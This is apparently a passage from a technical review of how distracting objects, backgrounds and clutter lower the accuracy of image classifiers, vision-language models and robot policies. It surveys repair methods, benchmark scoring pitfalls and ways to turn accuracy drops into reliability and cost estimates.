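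KL(p₀ ‖ p_N) = Σₐ p₀(a) log[p₀(a) / p_N(a)], summed over the options a.

Suppose a model gives four options probabilities of 0.7, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 when it sees the target alone. If a distractor changes them to 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the divergence is 0.25. If the distractor changes nothing, the divergence is zero. The training treats the clean probabilities, p₀, as fixed in this penalty, so the penalty pulls the distracted answer towards the clean one.

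With λ = 1, accuracy with five distractors rose by about 16 points under the stricter rule. The researchers also trained a model on the same pictures without the consistency term, which makes it possible to see where the gain came from:

| Model | Target alone | Five distractors | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.7% | 51.4% | 19.3 |
| Trained with distractors | 72.0% | 64.1% | 7.9 |
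| Trained with distractors and the consistency term | 74.8% | 67.0% | 7.8 |

Ordinary training on pictures with distractors accounts for 12.7 points of the gain. The consistency term added 2.9 points with five distractors and 2.8 without any, so it raised accuracy overall but hardly changed the drop caused by distractors. Its effect also depended on λ. With λ = 0.1, accuracy with five distractors was 63.8%, slightly lower than without the term.

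The term prevented some damage from the training. Accuracy on the clean MIMIC questions fell from 68.0% to 61.2% without it, but only to 67.9% with it. On What'sUp, clean accuracy fell from 92.2% to 88.4% even with the term.

More than half of the average gain came from CLEVR, where accuracy with five distractors rose from 36.4% to 79.5%. On MIMIC it rose by only 1.9 points. Training also raised accuracy by 16.7 points when the prompt named the right picture, which suggests that it reduced interference as well as selection failure. In the middle layers, the question's words attended more to the target and less to the distractors after training. This shift occurred with and without the consistency term, so it came from training on pictures with distractors.

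### Cutting out the object

A tester can isolate the target from distractions in the picture before the model classifies it. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) tested OCCAM, a method that needs no extra training. A segmentation program first marks the pixels of each object. OCCAM then places each object on a grey background, crops the picture around it and enlarges the crop. It chooses one of these crops for CLIP to classify.

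Choosing the right crop is the difficult part. In one version, OCCAM takes the crop to which CLIP gives the highest probability of the true label. This is impossible in real use, where nobody knows the label yet, but it estimates what the method could achieve with good selection. The other version takes the crop about which five CLIP models are most certain on average. The results for a large CLIP model were:

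| Test | Whole picture | Crop chosen by certainty | Crop chosen with the true label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds, worst group | 83.6% | 86.8% | 96.0% |
| UrbanCars, worst group | 87.2% | 95.2% | 100.0% |
| ImageNet-9, random backgrounds | 91.9% | 88.6% | 95.2% |
| ImageNet-D, unusual backgrounds | 17.6% | 60.4% | 68.0% |

("Worst group" is the accuracy on the hardest combination of object and surroundings, such as landbirds on water.)

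On ImageNet-9, isolating the object improved accuracy only when the true label was used to choose what to isolate. Without the label, isolation lowered accuracy by 3.3 points. UrbanCars is the closest to a distractor test because each picture contains a car, a background and a second object, such as a fire hydrant or a cow.

Using the true label to choose among many crops could inflate the results, because a crop of background might happen to lead the model to the right answer. Rubinstein and colleagues checked 100 Waterbirds pictures and found that this method had chosen something other than the bird in five of them. Accuracy with accurate outlines of the birds was 96.7%, close to the 96.0% in the table, so the inflation on this test seems small.

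OCCAM can also show how much of a loss has causes other than the background. CounterAnimals contains photographs of animals against common backgrounds, such as polar bears on snow, and less common ones, such as polar bears on dirt. CLIP was 15.0 points less accurate on the second group. With the animals isolated, the gap was still 8.5 points, so more than half of the original gap probably had other causes. The animals in the second group may have been harder to recognize regardless of background.

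### The cost of ignoring context

Removing the surroundings often lowers accuracy on ordinary pictures. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, gave the vision-language model SigLIP2 only a crop around the object, and its accuracy on ImageNet fell from 82.1% to 77.2%. Part of that loss came from crops that showed the wrong object or only part of the right one.

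Object detectors also missed more objects when Zlotnikov and colleagues replaced the objects' surroundings with a single colour. Misses rose by 13% on average over five detectors, although one detector missed slightly fewer. A plain colour contains no cues to a wrong object, so the extra misses probably come from the loss of useful context or the unnatural look of the pictures.

Training a network to ignore context can have a similar drawback. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) split the evidence for each class among the regions of an image. Let C be the amount by which a region's evidence favours the true class over a rival. Ordinary training rewards a high C in any region. Their method rewards it only inside the object and penalises |C| elsewhere, so the network learns to draw little evidence from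 the surroundings, whether for or against the true class. The method needs outlines of the objects during training but not afterwards.

On Waterbirds, the method raised accuracy on birds in the wrong surroundings from 41.7% to 73.3%, but lowered it on birds in their usual surroundings from 98.7% to 94.4%. On ImageNet, it raised accuracy on pictures with replaced backgrounds from 74.8% to 75.8%, but lowered it on ordinary pictures from 82.9% to 81.9%.

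This is worthwhile only if backgrounds are misleading often enough. On Waterbirds, accuracy rises by 31.6 points on pictures with mismatched backgrounds and falls by 4.3 points on the rest, so average accuracy improves if more than about 12% of the pictures have mismatched backgrounds. On ImageNet, the gain and the loss are both about one point, so roughly half of the pictures would need replaced backgrounds before average accuracy improved.

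Zlotnikov and colleagues trained detectors on a mixture that included pictures with altered surroundings, and accuracy improved on both original and altered pictures. Training of this kind therefore does not always reduce accuracy on the originals.

### Limiting context without removing it

Several researchers have tried to keep the useful part of the context. Janouskova and colleagues classify both a crop of the object and the whole picture, then choose between the two answers. They use the crop's answer if

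w × p > w₁ × p_F,

and the whole picture's answer otherwise. Here p and p_F are the model's confidence in its answers for the crop and the whole picture. w is the detector's score for how much the crop looks like a complete object, and w₁ is the highest such score in the picture. These are some of their results:

| Model and test | Whole picture | Crop | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| SigLIP2, ImageNet | 82.1% | 77.2% | 82.4% |
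| SigLIP2, Hard ImageNet | 74.4% | 57.3% | 73.1% |
| ConvNeXt, fungi | 47.6% | 45.0% | 48.2% |
| ConvNeXt, dogs on unfamiliar backgrounds | 37.9% | 94.3% | 83.0% |

(The ConvNeXt network for crops had extra training on crops.)

Combining the answers recovered the loss on ImageNet and kept most of the benefit on the dogs. The combined method still scored 11 points below the crop alone there, because a misleading background can make the model confident in a wrong answer. For fungi, the surroundings help identify the species, since many grow in particular places. On Hard ImageNet, whose classes are strongly linked to their surroundings, the combined method did slightly worse because it often failed to find the right object.

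In tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, marking the object for CLIP was less effective than removing the background. They used a version of CLIP that receives the object's outline but can still use the background. On Waterbirds, its accuracy in the worst group was 89.1% when the true label guided the choice of object, compared with 96.0% when they replaced the background with grey.

*Context is All You Need* (2026) changes the model's internal features instead of the picture. The researchers average the features of six to eight pictures of a setting, such as a beach or a farm, and add or subtract that average. For a cow on a beach, they subtracted "beach" and added "farm", the more usual setting for cows. Subtracting "beach" and adding "city" did not correct the answer. The method requires knowing which setting is misleading and which would help.

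Written words are easier to target, because some parts of CLIP specialise in reading. Each layer calculates attention several times in parallel, in units called heads. *Dyslexify* (Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) ranked the heads by how much attention they gave to written words. It then switched off those that made the model more likely to choose the word over the object, stopping before accuracy on ordinary pictures fell by one percentage point. This affected at most about 10% of the heads and raised accuracy by up to 22 percentage points on ImageNet pictures with misleading words. But it also makes the model worse at reading, which matters if the text is useful.

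Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, suppressed reading heads only when their output was unusually strong. They measured the strength φ of each head's output on pictures without text and calculated its mean μ and standard deviation σ. Their method then suppresses a head if (φ − μ) / σ exceeds a threshold. This kept the protection against misleading words with almost no loss of accuracy on clean pictures. However, the rule doesn't test whether a word is misleading, so it could also suppress a head that is reading a helpful label on a bottle.

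### Repairs and unfamiliar distractors

A repair may work only on the kind of distractor used to develop it. Networks trained with flankers at one distance from a digit did worse when the flankers were at another distance. The detector retrained on MetaOD's failures was tested only on ordinary driving scenes, so that test doesn't show whether the retraining helps with other kinds of added distractors.

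Background swapping has a similar limitation. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, started with pictures from the Waterbirds dataset in which every bird was in its usual surroundings. They separated the birds from the backgrounds, recombined them at random and trained a network on the results. Accuracy in the worst group rose from 33.4% to 92.2%. But the swapping created waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, the same combinations as in the test. The result therefore shows that swapping works on new pictures of those combinations, but little about how it works on new kinds of background.

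Setpal and Liu provide somewhat better evidence on this point, because their training pictures included no mismatched backgrounds, real or artificial. However, the gain on ImageNet was small, and they did not add separate objects as distractors. OCCAM improved results on several test collections without training on them. It has not been tested with systematically increasing numbers of extra objects, which would give it more crops to choose from and could make selection harder.

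The training by Huynh and colleagues carried over to new questions and pictures. They trained the model on everyday scenes, diagrams, medical images and geometry problems, none of which came from the five collections used for testing. They also tested it with three and five distractors, numbers not used in training. But every distractor was a whole irrelevant picture, chosen to be of a similar type to the target picture. The study provides no evidence that the trained model would do better with distractors inside the picture, such as a birdcage beside a dog or a misleading word on a mug.

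Hufe and colleagues tested a larger change in the distractor. They used words added by computer to choose which attention heads to switch off, and switching them off also improved accuracy on three collections of photographs with real written words. This is good evidence that the repair applies to writing in general, but it gives no reason to expect protection from other objects, since Mohammad and Younis found that a model's reliance on text did not reliably predict its reliance on the rest of the scene.

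## Naturally cluttered photographs and real-world reliability

Photographs of desks, kitchens and streets usually contain plenty of clutter already. Natural clutter avoids the side effects of pasting or redrawing, but there is no clean version of the same photograph. Testers have to compare cluttered photographs with different, tidier ones, or cut the clutter away.

### Photographs with several objects

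ImageNet's photographs came from web searches for the name of each class. Annotators then checked whether each photograph contained an object of that class, with instructions to ignore any clutter. They were not asked which of the other 999 classes were also in the picture. A photograph of a soldier in full dress can therefore be labeled only "pickelhaube" (a spiked German helmet), even though "military uniform" is also an ImageNet class.

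In *From ImageNet to Image Classification* (2020), Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues had annotators re-examine 10,000 ImageNet photographs, ten from each class. The annotators chose a label for each distinct object and identified the main one. They found objects from two or more ImageNet classes in 2,156 of the photographs.

Models were about 10 percentage points less accurate on these photographs when judged by the original labels. But the gap almost disappeared when Tsipras and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it named any object in the picture. The models had mostly named something that was there, such as the uniform instead of the helmet.

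For 650 of the 2,156 photographs, most annotators chose a different main object from the one in the ImageNet label, so a model that answers as most people would is marked wrong on them. Yet models gave the ImageNet label far more often than if they had picked one of the objects at random. Tsipras and colleagues suspect that the models had learned quirks of the dataset. Photographs labelled "pickelhaube" (a spiked helmet) often show uniforms too, but those labelled "military uniform" rarely show the helmet, so "pickelhaube" is the safer answer when both are visible. High accuracy on such photographs is therefore weak evidence that a model can ignore clutter.

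Accepting any object is lenient, because a model can be right in three ways on a picture with three accepted labels. The annotators chose from a shortlist built from the ImageNet label and the top five answers of ten models, so the object count misses any other object that all ten models overlooked. It also excludes clutter that belongs to none of the thousand classes.

In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) searched more thoroughly and found even more photographs with several objects. They trained their own annotators to draw a box around every ImageNet object that stands out at first sight. They found several classes in 33.3% of the validation photographs and judged about 12% of the original labels to be wrong. Because it is lenient to count a prediction as correct if it matches any of a photograph's labels, they also tested models on crops that contain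 only one annotated object each.

At an earlier stage of the same project, Kisel, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Large Language Models as Image Classifiers*, tested 13 models on the photographs from 625 classes. These are the results for four of them, with any valid label accepted:

| Model | Photographs with one label | Photographs with several labels |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-235B | 73.6% | 78.7% |
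| GPT-4o | 81.1% | 82.3% |
| SigLIP 2 (largest version) | 86.4% | 86.8% |
| EVA-02 | 89.1% | 90.4% |

Ten of the 13 models scored higher on the photographs with several labels, and the other three scored at most 1.7 points lower. So other objects in ordinary photographs seldom stop these models from recognising something correctly. However, this way of scoring cannot measure whether a model would name the particular object a user has in mind.

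### Cropping to the target

ObjectNet is a collection of photographs of household objects, taken by paid participants with a phone app from varied angles and against varied backgrounds. It shares 113 of its 313 categories with ImageNet. The 2019 ObjectNet paper reported that models scored 40 to 45 points lower on it than on ImageNet.

Borji (2021) argued in *Contemplating Real-World Object Classification* that part of this gap came from clutter, since most ImageNet photographs show one object in close-up. Borji drew a box around the target in all 18,574 photographs from the shared categories and gave the models only the contents of the box. Accuracy was 10 to 15 points higher than the published figures for whole photographs, and 20 to 30 points higher than when Borji ran the same code on whole photographs. Accuracy on bananas, for example, rose from 26.9% to 70.3%.

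Using the same code for both is the fairer comparison, but Borji's accuracies on whole photographs were lower than the published ones, which left more room for improvement. The ObjectNet team may have raised their models' accuracy by combining predictions from several altered copies of each picture. On either estimate, accuracy remained much lower on ObjectNet than on ImageNet.

When cropping a photograph to a box around an object improves recognition, the gain comes only partly from removing clutter. A network receives every picture at the same size, so cropping to a banana also makes the banana larger. A tester could separate the two effects by painting everything outside the box grey and keeping the banana at its original size. A person also had to find the banana before drawing the box, and finding it is part of the task in a cluttered kitchen.

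Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, let the computer do the cropping. They resized each photograph to 36 different scales and took nine crops at each, which gave 324 versions of every picture. They counted the picture as correct if the model gave the right label for at least one of them:

| Model | ImageNet, one standard crop | ImageNet, best of 324 | ObjectNet, one standard crop | ObjectNet, best of 324 |
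|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 56.2% | 90.0% | 14.2% | 59.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8% | 96.8% | 36.2% | 76.8% |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0% | 96.8% | 66.3% | 93.1% |
| A different random label for each crop | – | 32.4% | – | 100% |

Like OCCAM's best-crop results, these figures overstate what a model can do, because choosing the best crop requires knowing the answer. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of labelling any one crop correctly. With ten independent crops, the chance that at least one label is right is 1 − 0.8¹⁰ = 89%. But a user who doesn't know the answer has to pick a crop or take a vote, and a random pick is right only 20% of the time. The last row of the table is the extreme case, because it uses more crops than ObjectNet has classes. A program that tried every label in turn would score 100% without looking at the picture.

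The ImageNet results are far above the 32.4% that random labels would score, so luck cannot explain them. Taesiri and colleagues also narrowed the 324 crops to the 36 most useful, for which random labels would score 3.6%, and ResNet-50 still reached 94.5%. So even older networks can recognise most ImageNet objects in a well-framed crop. However, the 36 crops were the ones that had led to correct answers, so the 94.5% still depends on knowing the labels.

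A fixed rule, such as always enlarging the centre, can be applied without knowing the correct answer. On ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs, such a rule raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 0.09% to 14.58%. However, ImageNet-A deliberately includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so the model's accuracy started near zero and almost any change to the pictures would have raised it.

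ImageNet-Hard consists of photographs, drawn from several collections, that CLIP misclassified in all 324 versions. Other classifiers at the usual resolution of 224 pixels scored below 19% on it, so better framing would not solve most of these cases. Among ordinary ImageNet photographs, 0.39% were misclassified by every ImageNet-trained network in every version. Some were too dark or blurred, some showed an object in a rare form, and some contained an illusion, such as a shadow that looks like a staircase. Others showed many objects, not all of which had labels.

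### Size, viewpoint and rarity

Cluttered photographs differ from tidy ones in more than clutter. Suppose that clutter has no effect at all, and that a model recognises 95% of large objects and 75% of small ones. If 80% of the objects in tidy photographs are large, but only 20% of those in cluttered photographs are, the accuracies will be:

- Tidy: 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 75% = 91%.
- Cluttered: 0.2 × 95% + 0.8 × 75% = 79%.

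The 12-point difference comes entirely from object size. A tester who compared objects of similar size would find no difference.

Real image collections differ in both the number and size of the objects they show. *Robust Onion* (Pathak, Karuppasamy and colleagues, 2026) measured how well object detectors work on degraded images. With heavy pixelation, the detectors kept about 60% of their clean-image accuracy on ODinW-13, a group of 13 datasets, nearly twice the share they kept on COCO. But about half of the ODinW-13 images contain a single object, compared with 12% in COCO, and only about 10% of its objects are smaller than 32 by 32 pixels, compared with 42% in COCO. Degradation affected the detectors less when objects were large and when images contained few objects. Because these two traits occur together in ODinW-13, comparing it with COCO cannot show how much each contributes to the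 difference.

Viewpoint and rarity are harder to control than size. The volunteers who made ObjectNet photographed objects from unusual angles as well as in untidy rooms, and a chair seen from below is hard to recognise even in an empty room. Objects in a crowded garage may also be older or stranger than those in a shop's catalogue. They may appear beside unusual objects too, which lowered accuracy in the COCO photographs that Gairola and colleagues studied. A tester can match photographs for only a few of these properties.

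### Synthetic tests and natural failures

Artificial tests are a useful guide to real performance only if models that do well on them also do well on natural photographs. The largest studies of this question tested corruption and other kinds of image change rather than distractors, and their results seem to conflict.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 ImageNet classifiers under 213 conditions. The natural conditions used unmodified pictures from other sources, including ObjectNet and ImageNetV2. Researchers had built ImageNetV2 from new photographs by repeating the original ImageNet procedure. The synthetic conditions included noise, blur, artificial weather and adversarial changes to the pixels.

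Models that are more accurate on ImageNet also tend to be more accurate on new photographs. To remove this effect, Taori and colleagues defined effective robustness as

ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁).

Here acc₁ is a model's accuracy on the standard test, acc₂ is its accuracy on the new pictures, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy on the new pictures that ordinary models with the same standard accuracy usually reach. They estimated β by fitting a line to 78 models trained without any special measures. (They first rescaled the accuracies so that the relation became straight.)

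For example, suppose one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the standard test to 75% on the new pictures, and another's falls from 90% to 76%. Suppose ordinary models that score 80% on the standard test usually score 68% on the new pictures, and those that score 90% usually score 80%. The first model then has an effective robustness of +7 points and the second has −4, although the second is slightly more accurate on the new pictures.

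Effective robustness to corruption was only weakly correlated with effective robustness on ImageNetV2 (0.24), and the correlation for adversarial changes was −0.05. Most methods designed to make models more robust did not help on the natural photographs. Training on much more data was the main exception, but its gains were small and inconsistent. The best model trained this way lost 7.5 points on ImageNetV2, compared with the 8.6 points expected from its standard accuracy.

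Taori and colleagues note that these results are averages over many corruptions. Some individual corruptions, such as changes in brightness, predicted performance on the new photographs better than others. But models trained on images with altered brightness did not do much better on them, so the relation was probably not causal.

Part of the drop in accuracy on natural photographs may also come from scoring. *The Impact of the Single-Label Assumption in Image Recognition Benchmarking* (2024) attributes much of the 11–14% fall in accuracy on ImageNetV2 to photographs with several valid labels. If so, there is little reason to expect a model that handles corrupted images well to do better on ImageNetV2, since the fall has little to do with how clearly the model can make out the object.

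Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025), in *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They studied semantic segmentation, in which a model labels every pixel, for example as "road" or "car". They took models trained on street scenes from the Cityscapes collection and tested them on Cityscapes pictures with 15 synthetic corruptions, and on real street scenes at night and in fog, rain and snow. The average scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.76.

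The result varied greatly with the type of weather:

| Synthetic corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did, so a synthetic condition that looks realistic to people can still be the wrong test of real-world performance.

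Agnihotri and colleagues compared raw scores, while Taori and colleagues first removed the part that standard accuracy could predict. Suppose three models score 60%, 70% and 80% on clean pictures, and each loses 10 points under synthetic corruption and 10 points in real fog. Their raw scores on the two tests correlate perfectly, but clean accuracy would have predicted the fog scores equally well. Some of the 0.76 correlation probably arises this way, because a better segmentation model tends to do better on every test.

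The tasks differ too. Artificial snow imitates one of the real conditions in the segmentation study, but no corruption imitates the difference between ImageNet and ImageNetV2, which comes from how people gathered and chose the photographs. The results are therefore compatible. A synthetic test can help to choose the model that will work best in similar conditions, but a method that improves synthetic scores may not improve results on natural photographs of a different kind. Correlated losses can also differ in size. For example, a 10-point drop in artificial snow could accompany a 20-point drop in real snow.

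Neither study inserted any objects. Corruption is also a poor substitute for distractors, because reasoning models had larger losses on Distract-Bench that tests with corrupted images did not reveal. The closest evidence on distractors comes from the SCAM study, which found that handwritten and typed words caused similar average drops for VLMs. The surgical-ink study used real marks but put them beside every mole, which doctors do not do.

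*Stress-Testing Visual Recognition and Reasoning in the Goldilocks Zone* (2026) checked whether models lose accuracy on generated images simply because the images look synthetic. It used an image generator to draw plain pictures of ImageNet classes, without any of the difficult edits it was testing. Models recognised these at least as well as usual, so a synthetic look does not by itself lower accuracy. This supports using generated edits to test models, but it does not show how often anything like those edits occurs in real photographs.

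### Robots among distractors

Robot tests provide more direct evidence of real-world reliability, because testers can put real objects on a table. They also show harms that classification tests cannot, since a distractor can make a robot arm pick up the wrong object or knock something over while reaching for the right one.

The models in these tests take camera images and an instruction, such as "put spoon on towel", and produce robot movements. *Distracted Robot* reports that in 6,000 simulated scenes with up to 12 added objects, the success rate fell from 74.3% to 48.0% for the model CogACT and from 71.1% to 47.0% for another, π0. Only about 10% of attempts succeeded without touching a distractor, so many of the counted successes included collisions. Although their averages were similar, the two models had different weaknesses, and π0 succeeded in only about 45% of the scenes where CogACT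 did.

The researchers gave each scene a clutter score based on how much colour, contrast and edge direction vary in views from the robot's camera and from above. The robot generally succeeded less often as the score rose, both in the simulator and with a real arm. A score like this could help testers compare a test scene with a workplace, because they can calculate it for both.

The position of a distractor can matter more than its appearance. *LIBERO-VPro* (2026) tested six robot models in simulation with distractors that shared the target's category, colour, shape or use, stood where the target usually stands, or blocked the usual path of the arm. These are success rates for five of the models:

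| Model | No distractor | Same category | Same colour | In the target's usual place | In the arm's path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.0% | 80.0% | 92.8% | 4.3% | 31.8% |
| π0.5 | 97.2% | 88.3% | 93.0% | 22.3% | 36.0% |
| FastWAM | 98.8% | 92.3% | 94.5% | 4.8% | 38.5% |
| LingBot-VA | 97.0% | 92.3% | 91.5% | 8.0% | 47.5% |
| LaWAM | 98.5% | 88.8% | 94.0% | 14.5% | 34.8% |

A distractor of the same category as the target lowered success by 5 to 17 points, while one in the target's usual place lowered it by 75 to 94. The grippers also touched only the distractor much more often when it stood in that place. The models had apparently learned to reach for a location instead of looking for the target. When the researchers hid the target from the cameras to varying degrees in another part of the test, the six models still succeeded in 81–93% of trials on average. This probably means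 that the models made little use of the sight of the target, not that they were robust to occlusion.

The distractor alone does not explain the very large drop. To put another object in the target's usual place, the researchers had to move the target, and a robot that reaches for a remembered position would fail even if that place were empty. None of the six distractor conditions tests this. A tester could move the target, leave its usual place empty and compare the results.

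The effect was as strong with a real robot arm. Two models each attempted two tasks ten times in each setup. They succeeded in 36 of 40 attempts under normal conditions, and in one of 40 when the target was moved nearby and another object was put in its place.

Similar-looking objects can do more harm when there are many of them. In *Overcoming Visual Clutter in Vision Language Action Models via Concept-Gated Visual Distillation*, Song, Kodagoda and colleagues (2026) surrounded a spoon with 18 related objects, such as forks and spatulas, and π0 put the spoon on the towel in only 43.0% of simulated attempts. When a program painted the distractors out of the camera image before π0 received it, success rose to 77.5%. The objects were still on the table, so the gain came from changing the image, not from clearing obstacles. Covering the distractors with a flat average colour raised success only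 to 56.5%, probably because the blocks of colour were distracting too.

Clutter is not always harmful, even for the same model. When the task was to put a carrot on a plate, a moderate amount of clutter slightly improved success, and painting it out made the robots do worse. Song and colleagues suggest that a few extra objects made the scene more like the busy ones the models had trained on.

*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) tested robots in simulated rooms without training them for the task. The best of five models picked up the target in only 18.0% of 1,000 cluttered scenes. With five or more objects close to the target, each model succeeded less than half as often as with none. In a sample of 200 scenes, almost all of the additional failures happened because the robot reached for the wrong object.

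They also checked the simulation against 295 attempts by real robots in cluttered scenes. The five models ranked in the same order in both, which had a 1 in 120 probability of happening by chance, and the success rates correlated at 0.79. This is some of the best evidence that an artificial distractor test can predict which robot will do better in real clutter. But with only five models, the 95% interval for the correlation runs from about −0.3 to 0.99. The comparison also uses raw success rates, as the segmentation study did, so it may mostly reflect general skill.

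### From a drop to a reliability estimate

Even a test that matched real clutter perfectly would not give the reliability of a model in use, because that depends on how often each kind of scene occurs. Suppose a model works in a place with the following mixture of scenes (the numbers are invented):

| Scenes | Share in use | Accuracy | Errors per 1,000 scenes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tidy | 70% | 90% | 70 |
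| Moderately cluttered | 25% | 84% | 40 |
| Heavily cluttered | 5% | 60% | 20 |

The expected accuracy is

0.70 × 90% + 0.25 × 84% + 0.05 × 60% = 87%.

A test with equal numbers of each kind would average (90% + 84% + 60%) / 3 = 78%, which is nine points too low. In a warehouse where half of the scenes are heavily cluttered, 30% moderately cluttered and 20% tidy, the expected accuracy would be 73%, so the same test average would be about five points too high.

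A claim about reliability therefore needs more than the drop. It also needs:

- the frequency of each kind of clutter where the model will work
- the severity of the clutter, since a drop at one level may not hold at another
- the cost of each kind of error
- the chance that someone or something will detect a failure before it does harm.

Few studies measure how often clutter occurs. Guru and colleagues had an AI model, Claude Fable 5.1, count the objects near the target in 396 recordings from DROID, a large collection of robot demonstrations. It found none in 13.6% of the recordings and five or more in 9.3%. The scarcity of heavily cluttered recordings helps explain why robots trained on DROID struggle in dense clutter. The people who made the recordings chose what to put on the table, so these percentages are not estimates of clutter in homes or factories.

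*CNS-Bench* (2025), a test that alters images in gradual steps, found that the ranking of classifiers can change from one level of severity to the next, which an overall average does not show. A buyer whose scenes are mostly tidy may therefore need a different model than a buyer whose scenes are mostly crowded.

Cost and detection can be combined with the other two. If fᵢ is the share of scenes of kind i, aᵢ the accuracy on them, dᵢ the share of errors that a check catches and cᵢ the cost of an error that gets through, then

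expected cost per scene = Σᵢ fᵢ (1 − aᵢ)(1 − dᵢ) cᵢ.

Suppose that the check catches 80% of errors in tidy scenes, 60% in moderate clutter and 20% in heavy clutter. Out of 1,000 scenes, 14, 16 and 16 errors then get through. If an undetected error costs 1 unit in the first two kinds of scene but 10 in heavy clutter, where a robot may break something, the total cost is 14 + 16 + 160 = 190 units. Heavy clutter makes up 5% of the scenes and 84% of the cost. (The formula leaves out the cost of false alarms and of dealing with the errors that the check does catch.)

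This makes it important to measure accuracy precisely in rare scenes. A random sample of 1,000 scenes would contain only about 50 with heavy clutter, so the 60% accuracy in those scenes would have a margin of error of about 14 points. An error of that size would change overall accuracy by only 0.7 points, but the cost by about 54 units. A tester can reduce the margin to 3 points by collecting 1,000 heavily cluttered scenes separately, and can still give them a weight of 5% in the total.

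Automatic checks are not yet good at detecting failures in clutter. Guru and colleagues had four VLMs classify videos of the robots' attempts into five outcomes, one of which was success. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, averaged 51.6% accuracy. The models often reported that the gripper had touched an object when it hadn't, and they classified many successful attempts as failed grasps. Such a checker uses the same sort of images as the robot, so a distractor that misleads the robot may also mislead the checker. Testers should therefore measure how many errors the checker catches in cluttered scenes rather than rely on the figure from tidy ones.
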